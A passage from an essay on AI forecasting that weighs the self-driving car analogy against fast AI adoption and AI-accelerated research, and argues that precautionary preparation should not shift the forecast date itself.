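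The analogy may not hold, because software can spread without vehicles or official approval. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users set the pace, not the most cautious institutions. Hospitals may have no good AI tool for sepsis, but the paper cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. These figures include anyone who uses AI at all, so they are consistent with the small share of working hours that Narayanan cites.

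The project's other objection, which Patel found persuasive, is that AI companies will be the first to use AI for research, where few regulations apply. Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that automated research could compress a great deal of progress into a single year, citing METR's finding that AI is already speeding up work at Anthropic. The history of self-driving cars contains no comparable effect because the cars never designed their own successors.

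Self-driving cars are most relevant to forecasts for robots, medical devices and other AI systems that can injure someone before a person has time to check their work. They are much less relevant to forecasts for AI that writes code or runs experiments inside the company that built it. Even where the analogy holds, it is a single case, and the gap it suggests applies to the deployment date.

### Preparing early without moving the forecast

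People sometimes forecast an early date because being unprepared would be worse than preparing too soon. That is a good reason to act early, but not to change the forecast. A measure that costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $10 billion is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss exceeds 10 per cent, even if the median date is decades away.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 per cent, while Erdil put it at 20 per cent. They agreed that society needs a workable plan in either case. Both probabilities are high enough to justify preparing, so they didn't need to settle the date first.

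Moving the date earlier as a precaution would also mislead people who face the opposite risk. A company deciding when to replace its delivery fleet with driverless vans may lose more by buying too early than too late. It needs the same honest median and range as a government preparing for a disaster, and can then add its own margin in the other direction. If the forecaster has already moved the date and the government adds its own margin, the precaution counts twice.
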